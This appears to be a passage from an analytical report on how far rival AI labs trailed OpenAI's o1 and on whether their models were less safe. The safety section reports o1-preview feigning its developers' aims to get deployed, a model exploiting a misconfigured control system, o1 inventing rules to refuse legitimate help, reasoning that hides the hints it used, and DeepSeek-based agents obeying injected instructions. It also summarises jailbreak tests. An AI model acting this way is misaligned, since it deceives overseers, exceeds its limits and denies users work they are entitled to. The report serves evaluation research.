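| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 | 131.1–139.1 |
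| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 142.7–147.6 |

Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, so scores shift slightly between versions. An earlier version gave o1 a score of 141.

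DeepSeek's R1 scored four points above o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September, and three points below o1, which it released in December. By the METR comparison, o1's three-point lead would mean it could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as R1 could. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival model to score higher.

Epoch AI also counts how long each model stayed at the top. o1-mini, which scored slightly higher than o1-preview, led for 96 days until developers got o1. o1 then led for 98 days, until Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, so OpenAI's first reasoning models held first place for 194 days. GPT-4 had led for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

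Google held first place for 22 days before OpenAI took it back with o3. o3 and its successors kept OpenAI in the lead until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's second lead lasted 216 days, longer than its first.

#### How certain the order is

Epoch AI ranks models by its best estimates, even when two models are too close to separate with confidence. The intervals for o1-preview and R1 overlap, as do those for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so R1 may have been no better overall than o1-preview, and Gemini 2.5 Pro no better than o1. But R1's interval ends at 140.8 and o1's begins at 140.9, so o1's advantage over R1 is one of the better supported differences in the table.

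Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did not really overtake o1, OpenAI led without interruption for more than 14 months, from September 2024 until at least November 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released 220 days after o1 reached developers, was the first open-weight model to score higher than o1. DeepSeek arguably caught up earlier, after 162 days, with its May update of R1, which scored 0.7 points below o1. When Epoch AI compares countries, it treats models within one point of each other as equal, and by that rule the two models tied.

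The index can't settle what happened in November 2024, because Epoch AI has no ECI for DeepSeek's preview or for QwQ-32B-Preview.

### Looking backward and looking forward

People often give a gap in months without saying how they measured it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

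For o1 and R1, the two give very different results. Looking backward from R1's release on 20 January 2025 means finding when OpenAI reached R1's score of 139.7 points. No OpenAI model had exactly that score. The closest below it was o1-mini, released 130 days before R1, and the closest above it was o1, which developers had had for 34 days. The gap is therefore between 34 and 130 days. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, passed R1's score in mid-November 2024. By that estimate, the gap is 67 days.

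OpenAI released o1 to developers on 17 December 2024, and it took 220 days for an open-weight model to score higher. This gap was more than three times the backward-looking estimate from the trend line.

The numbers differ because OpenAI improved in jumps. When DeepSeek released R1, it had caught up with OpenAI's September models but still lacked most of the improvement between those models and o1. A backward-looking gap counts only the improvement a follower has already matched. A forward-looking gap also includes the rest, so it remains a forecast until the follower catches up.

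### Other tests, other answers

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, compares closed and open-weight models on 17 separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. R1 was the first open-weight model to cross several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first, a gap of 4.3 months.

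That figure is the 130 days between the two releases. The method adds evidence that R1 matched o1-preview on several tests, but not on all of them. On tests where R1 fell short, the lag is counted until a later open model matched o1-preview. The method also involves some judgement, because few benchmarks have results for every major model. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which data points to accept, and the analysts overruled it in some cases.

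Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, found a longer delay in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They chose benchmarks typical of the period, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, ran most of the tests themselves, and set the best result of the period to 100. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. The May 2025 update of R1 closed that gap, 8.5 months after the release of o1-preview and 5.7 months after the release of the full o1 in December 2024.

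They considered R1's 12.1-point deficit small because Meta's Llama 2 had been 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But they wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though a model can score close to a rival on examinations and still be much less useful.

The followers look weakest on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for strange machine-learning problems that require careful study of the data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with OpenAI's. R1's May update was better but still fell short of o1. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had only roughly drawn level with DeepSeek.

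This conflicts with the ECI, on which a Qwen3 model had passed o1 by then. Both results can be right, because WeirdML tests one kind of difficult programming and the ECI averages over many subjects. The post describes its conclusions as tentative and based on very little data. It also compares open models with closed ones, so it doesn't show how long Google or Anthropic needed to match o1.

### The lead that outsiders could not see

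All these measures start when OpenAI released a model, but its researchers had been working on reasoning for much longer. They published their paper on step-by-step scoring in May 2023, 15 months before o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues also see OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs, as a sign of its direction. The November 2023 press reports about Q* credited the project with solving some grade-school mathematics problems. In July 2024, further reports described the work under a new name, Strawberry.

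Measured from the first reports of Q* to the release of R1, OpenAI's lead would be about 14 months. But that overstates its lead in ability, since the grade-school math problems Q* reportedly solved are much easier than the AIME problems o1 was tested on. The gap is better evidence of a head start in research, though rivals also had unpublished work, such as Google's earlier reinforcement learning.

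OpenAI's lead with o3 is clearer because the company showed its results in public. It previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March, OpenAI had had a stronger system for three months, at least on the tests it had shown. On the ECI, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of the released o3 on 9 July 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro became the first rival to score clearly higher 333 days after the preview. But the released o3 was not the model OpenAI had previewed, so its score is only a rough guide to what the company had in December.

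Companies also finish training their models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and launched it 218 days later. A company that spends less time on testing can therefore appear closer to the leader than it is.

#### Weil's estimate

Kevin Weil, who could see OpenAI's unreleased models, gave the company's best-known estimate of its own lead at the HumanX conference in Las Vegas on 11 March 2025. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025), he was asked whether language models were becoming a commodity and said they were not. He thought the days of a 12-month lead were probably gone, but added, "I do think we have a three-to-six month lead". Two days later, an AFP story published by Channels TV as *DeepSeek dims shine of AI stars* (2025) spread a shorter version of the remark.

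Weil did not explain how he arrived at the estimate, and he had a commercial reason to defend OpenAI's advantage. His account of the past fits the ECI well, since GPT-4 had led for almost 12 months. His estimate of the current lead is harder to judge. Among released models, OpenAI lost first place to Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks later. If he was thinking of o3, which was still unreleased, he was about right, because Grok 4 roughly matched it four months after he spoke.

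Weil also said that OpenAI was now producing a new model about every three months, instead of every six to nine months as before. At that pace, a lead of three to six months amounted to one or two models. Jeff Seibert, the head of the accounting-software company Digits, disagreed with him on stage. Seibert expected OpenAI to stay ahead but thought the difference would shrink and stop mattering for many uses.

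### Open and Chinese models in 2026

Followers have remained some months behind, though estimates of the gap still depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 ECI points. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required a higher score from the open model, the gap grew to six months. Under its usual rule, it had found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

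Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open-weight models were only three months behind over much the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lag for open models was shorter partly because they were judged by a looser rule, and partly because Meta's open-weight Llama models were ahead of Chinese ones for some of that time.

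The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. Developers of open models may be training towards the public tests or failing to remove the questions from their training data. But the private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and some of those companies run the models badly.

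Two indexes gave different gaps for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. On an index of mostly programming and agent tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. To measure the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese company would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The fitted trends for Moonshot and Z.ai suggested December 2026, almost nine months after that release.

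Epoch AI's scores also show how long Chinese developers took to pass earlier leaders, which are completed forward-looking gaps:

| Leading model | First Chinese model with a higher ECI | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (12 September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025) | 130 |
| o1 (17 December 2024) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (25 July 2025) | 220 |
| o3 (16 April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 286 |
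| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | Qwen3.7-Max (19 May 2026) | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | 217 |

By 1 September 2026, no Chinese model had passed GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March.

R1's 130 days is still the shortest time in the table, partly because OpenAI released an early version of o1 first. The record also fits the finding in *How far behind are open models?* that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues conclude the opposite, that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. They measure from the first important model of each era and use different benchmarks for each. For the latest era they used programming and agent tasks, on which open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and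 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

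## Were the followers' models less safe?

DeepSeek-R1 was much easier to misuse than o1 when people ran it without extra protection, and several independent tests support this. There is less evidence about the other followers. Anthropic reported extensive tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model. Moonshot and xAI published no safety results with their models, and Google published none for its first reasoning model.

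### What each company published

OpenAI published its first o1 system card with o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Outside experts had been searching for weaknesses since early August, and METR and Apollo Research had run their own evaluations. METR had the models for two weeks at most and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour, gave o1-preview a goal in artificial scenarios and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes pretended to share the developers' aim so that they would deploy it. Apollo did not think o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, but recommended monitoring the chain of thought in high-stakes uses.

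OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk, the highest level its rules allowed for release, partly because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also disclosed that when a hacking exercise failed to start, a version of the model without the final safety training found a misconfigured control system and used it to get the answer anyway.

OpenAI published a separate system card for the full o1 on 5 December. Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had done much of the testing on an earlier, weaker version of the model. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes had also tested o1 before its release, and they published their findings on 18 December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, against 35% for the best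 earlier model. On a British set, it solved 36%, against 46% for the best earlier model.

| Model | Release | Main safety document | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | System card | Same day |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | Short warning in the model card | At release |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | System card | Same day |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | None | – |
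| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Supplement to the *Nature* paper | September 2025 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | System card | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card | Mid-April 2025 |

Among the followers, Anthropic came closest to OpenAI's practice. It tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during training and ran trials to see whether the model helped people with tasks related to dangerous weapons. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports some improvement in the participants' results. Anthropic decided that its existing safeguards were sufficient, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger ones.

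Alibaba warned in QwQ's model card on Hugging Face that the model had only basic safety measures, which needed "significant enhancement". DeepSeek's and Moonshot's January reports described training and benchmark results but included no safety scores.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's full list, has no entry for Flash Thinking. According to a footnote there, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experiment. Flash Thinking was also experimental, which may be why it has no card. Google published a card for the ordinary 2.0 Flash on 15 April 2025, four months after the model's release. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a one-point fall in violations, so readers can't tell how often either model produced violations.

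Gemini 2.5 Pro caused more dispute. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released it without a safety report, and that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google called such suggestions "inaccurate". OpenAI had also been late with a safety report that winter. It launched deep research on 2 February, but its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February.

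xAI had still not changed its practice by July, when it released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long record of warnings about AI. xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, in August.

### Outside tests of R1

Outsiders tested R1 far more than the other followers' models because it was famous and anyone could download it. On 31 January 2025 Cisco, the networking company, published the result that drew the most attention. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. They used an automated method to look for jailbreaks, which are rewordings or tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They found jailbreaks that worked on R1 for all 50 prompts, for less than $50 in total.

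Fortune (2025) also covered the test, in which o1-preview complied with 26% of the prompts. The other models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. The sample of 50 prompts is small but enough to separate R1 from o1-preview. R1's true rate was probably at least 94%, and o1-preview's between 16% and 40%. The sample is too small to separate R1 from the worst of the other models, which complied with all but two prompts.

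Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and chains of thought, might have weakened R1's safeguards. Cisco's own results give little support for this, because OpenAI had also trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning to write chains of thought, and o1-preview did best in Cisco's tests. Scores also depend on the attack. In OpenAI's September system card, a different automated method got past o1-preview's refusals 56% of the time and o1-mini's 85% of the time.

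Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about biological weapons that is hard to find online or in textbooks. In February 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no figures and didn't identify the model, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet in this respect, though later ones might be.

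Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, used a much larger set of 1,260 prompts. The prompts covered 14 subjects, from financial crime to self-harm, in a range of writing styles. An older OpenAI model classified the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer not classified as safe. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek's model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

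The tenfold gap is a fair guide to what users of the two systems tested would have encountered, but it is poor evidence of how well the two companies had trained their models. OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted every block as a safe answer. They ran DeepSeek's model on their own server, with no such filter. They also used the 70-billion-parameter version, which is a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, not R1 itself.

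The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published a broader evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, the May update of R1 and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rates the May update the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the update still complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

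CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by reading files and messages and using software. An attacker can hide instructions in what an agent reads. Agents built on the May update were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models, and in a simulated environment some sent fraudulent emails or gave away passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

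The announcement was openly political. It quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for presentation to explain, and DeepSeek's own tests of R1 had just shown much the same weakness.

### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published its safety tests that September in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It had written 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 sensitive subjects, then combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers. DeepSeek tested its own models with and without the external filter that it calls a risk control system:

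| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% |
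| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% |

The filter first compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and V3 decides whether to withdraw the answer. Under jailbreaks, the filter cut the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly by refusing, which the filtered model did for 87.3% of those prompts.

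Without the filter, R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain questions. The two models also scored almost the same on safety when DeepSeek translated its test into 50 languages. R1's distinctive weakness was jailbreaks, to which it gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o and seven times as often as o1.

DeepSeek interpreted some of its results generously. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about crime, the highest rate in the comparison. DeepSeek wrote that R1 handled these questions exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter. Only 35% of R1's responses on HarmBench were safe, which DeepSeek blamed on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright accounts for about a quarter of HarmBench's text prompts, so it can't explain most of the failures.

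The other companies' models also had safety systems, and DeepSeek counted those systems' automatic refusals as safe. For someone choosing between online services, the filtered R1 is therefore the right one to compare with o1, and it did about as well. But anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek recommended that developers build a similar filter, but even if careful companies do, malicious users won't.

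### Did reasoning make the models safer?

OpenAI argued that it could. OpenAI attributed part of o1's resistance to misuse to deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Older chatbots mostly learned from examples of good and bad answers and had to infer the rules. A paper that OpenAI published on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, describes the method:

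1. Take a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Give it a request together with the relevant safety policy, and have it reason about the policy and answer.
2. Have a second model, which also has the policy, score the results. Keep the good ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model rewards answers that follow the policy. It does not see the chain of thought at this stage, so the model has less reason to write thoughts that merely look good.

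OpenAI reported in its December system card that o1 gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and deliberative alignment was not the only difference between the models. But Cisco's and DeepSeek's results also favour o1 over GPT-4o.

The method can go wrong if the model invents a rule. When one user asked for help with a study plan for a university application, o1 refused on the grounds that this would be academic cheating, although OpenAI had no policy against such help. OpenAI's monitor found invented policies in 0.09% of about 100,000 responses. In DeepSeek's test, o1 refused half of the plain questions, while Claude refused under 4% and had only a slightly higher rate of unsafe answers than o1.

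R1's results show that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safe. DeepSeek built R1 and the V3 chatbot on the same base model, yet R1 was more than twice as likely as V3 to give an unsafe answer to a jailbreak. Their later training differed throughout, so reasoning may not be the cause. One possible explanation is that a model trained mainly to work through whatever problem it receives will treat a jailbreak the same way and accept its false premise.

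#### Harmful text in the reasoning

A model can write harmful details in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. When DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without the filter, 58% of the responses were judged safe based on the answers alone, but only 35% when the reasoning was included. On another test, Do-Not-Answer, including the reasoning made almost no difference.

OpenAI avoided most of this problem by showing only summaries. It trained the summariser to leave out forbidden content, and found that the summary added such content to an otherwise acceptable response in 0.06% of cases. Anthropic, which showed the raw text, acknowledged in its card that visible reasoning might help people jailbreak the model, but judged that the benefits to users and safety researchers were worth the risk for now.

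#### Undisclosed hints

Visible reasoning helps people supervise a model only if it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option, or the answer itself in a file the model was apparently not supposed to see. If the model switched to the hinted option, it had very probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

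Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, often because they included an elaborate justification for the hinted answer.

Further reinforcement learning for correct answers made an earlier Claude model's reasoning more candid at first, but its candour levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. R1, despite its weak safeguards, was no worse overall than Claude on this measure. The researchers did not include o1, whose reasoning OpenAI kept hidden. The results weaken both the case for showing reasoning to users and OpenAI's plan to monitor it in private, because neither users nor a monitor can see a motive that the model never writes down. A monitor can still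 catch the many motives that do appear, as OpenAI's did with the made-up brownie recipes.

### Was speed to blame?

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the followers' models were less safe. Fortune reported that he called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw a "race to the bottom" on safety and openness as companies hurried to release their models. Google's and OpenAI's documents both arrived three weeks late, and haste is a plausible reason.

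Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the larger gaps. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3, under the same competitive pressure, and had a full system card ready. xAI had five more months before Grok 4 and still published no system card at launch. DeepSeek had four months between R1 and its May update, which complied with nearly every jailbroken request in CAISI's test. The differences in documentation look more like the result of company policy than of lack of time.

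Rules and public promises mattered too. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all signed voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess severe risks and be open about how they did so. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not. xAI's case shows that a promise guaranteed little, though the company later became more forthcoming. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. By then California had a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, and xAI (2025) stated in its safety framework that it complied. But xAI had published its first card before the governor signed that law, so the law can't be the only reason the company became more open.

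China's 2023 regulations on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, which may help explain why DeepSeek attached its filter to its service and not to the downloadable model. The filter's standards also prohibit some content that most people wouldn't call dangerous, such as advice on getting around network restrictions and predictions of a stock-market crash within six months.

Open weights made the consequences worse because DeepSeek could not add its filter to copies that other people were running. But they don't fully explain R1's weakness. Qwen2.5-72B, also an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of DeepSeek's jailbreaks, about a third of R1's rate. DeepSeek could evidently have trained R1 to resist them better before releasing it.

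### Later DeepSeek models

By spring 2026 DeepSeek had made its models better at refusing direct harmful requests, but not at resisting attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on requests related to terrorism, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request, but under three simple attacks it complied with 98–100% of requests in every subject. One attack was a publicly posted jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

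FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so the objection to testing bare weights is weaker here than it was for R1. The American government's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST on 1 May, covers capability and cost but reports no safety tests.

Closed models also have weaknesses that a single test can miss. Cisco's 2025 headline relied on one attack success rate, and in May 2026 the company reconsidered that kind of measure. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. They concluded that a single-prompt success rate may not be enough on its own for a safety decision. A company that finds such a weakness in its closed model can change the model or its filter for all users at once, while DeepSeek can do so only for users of its own service.
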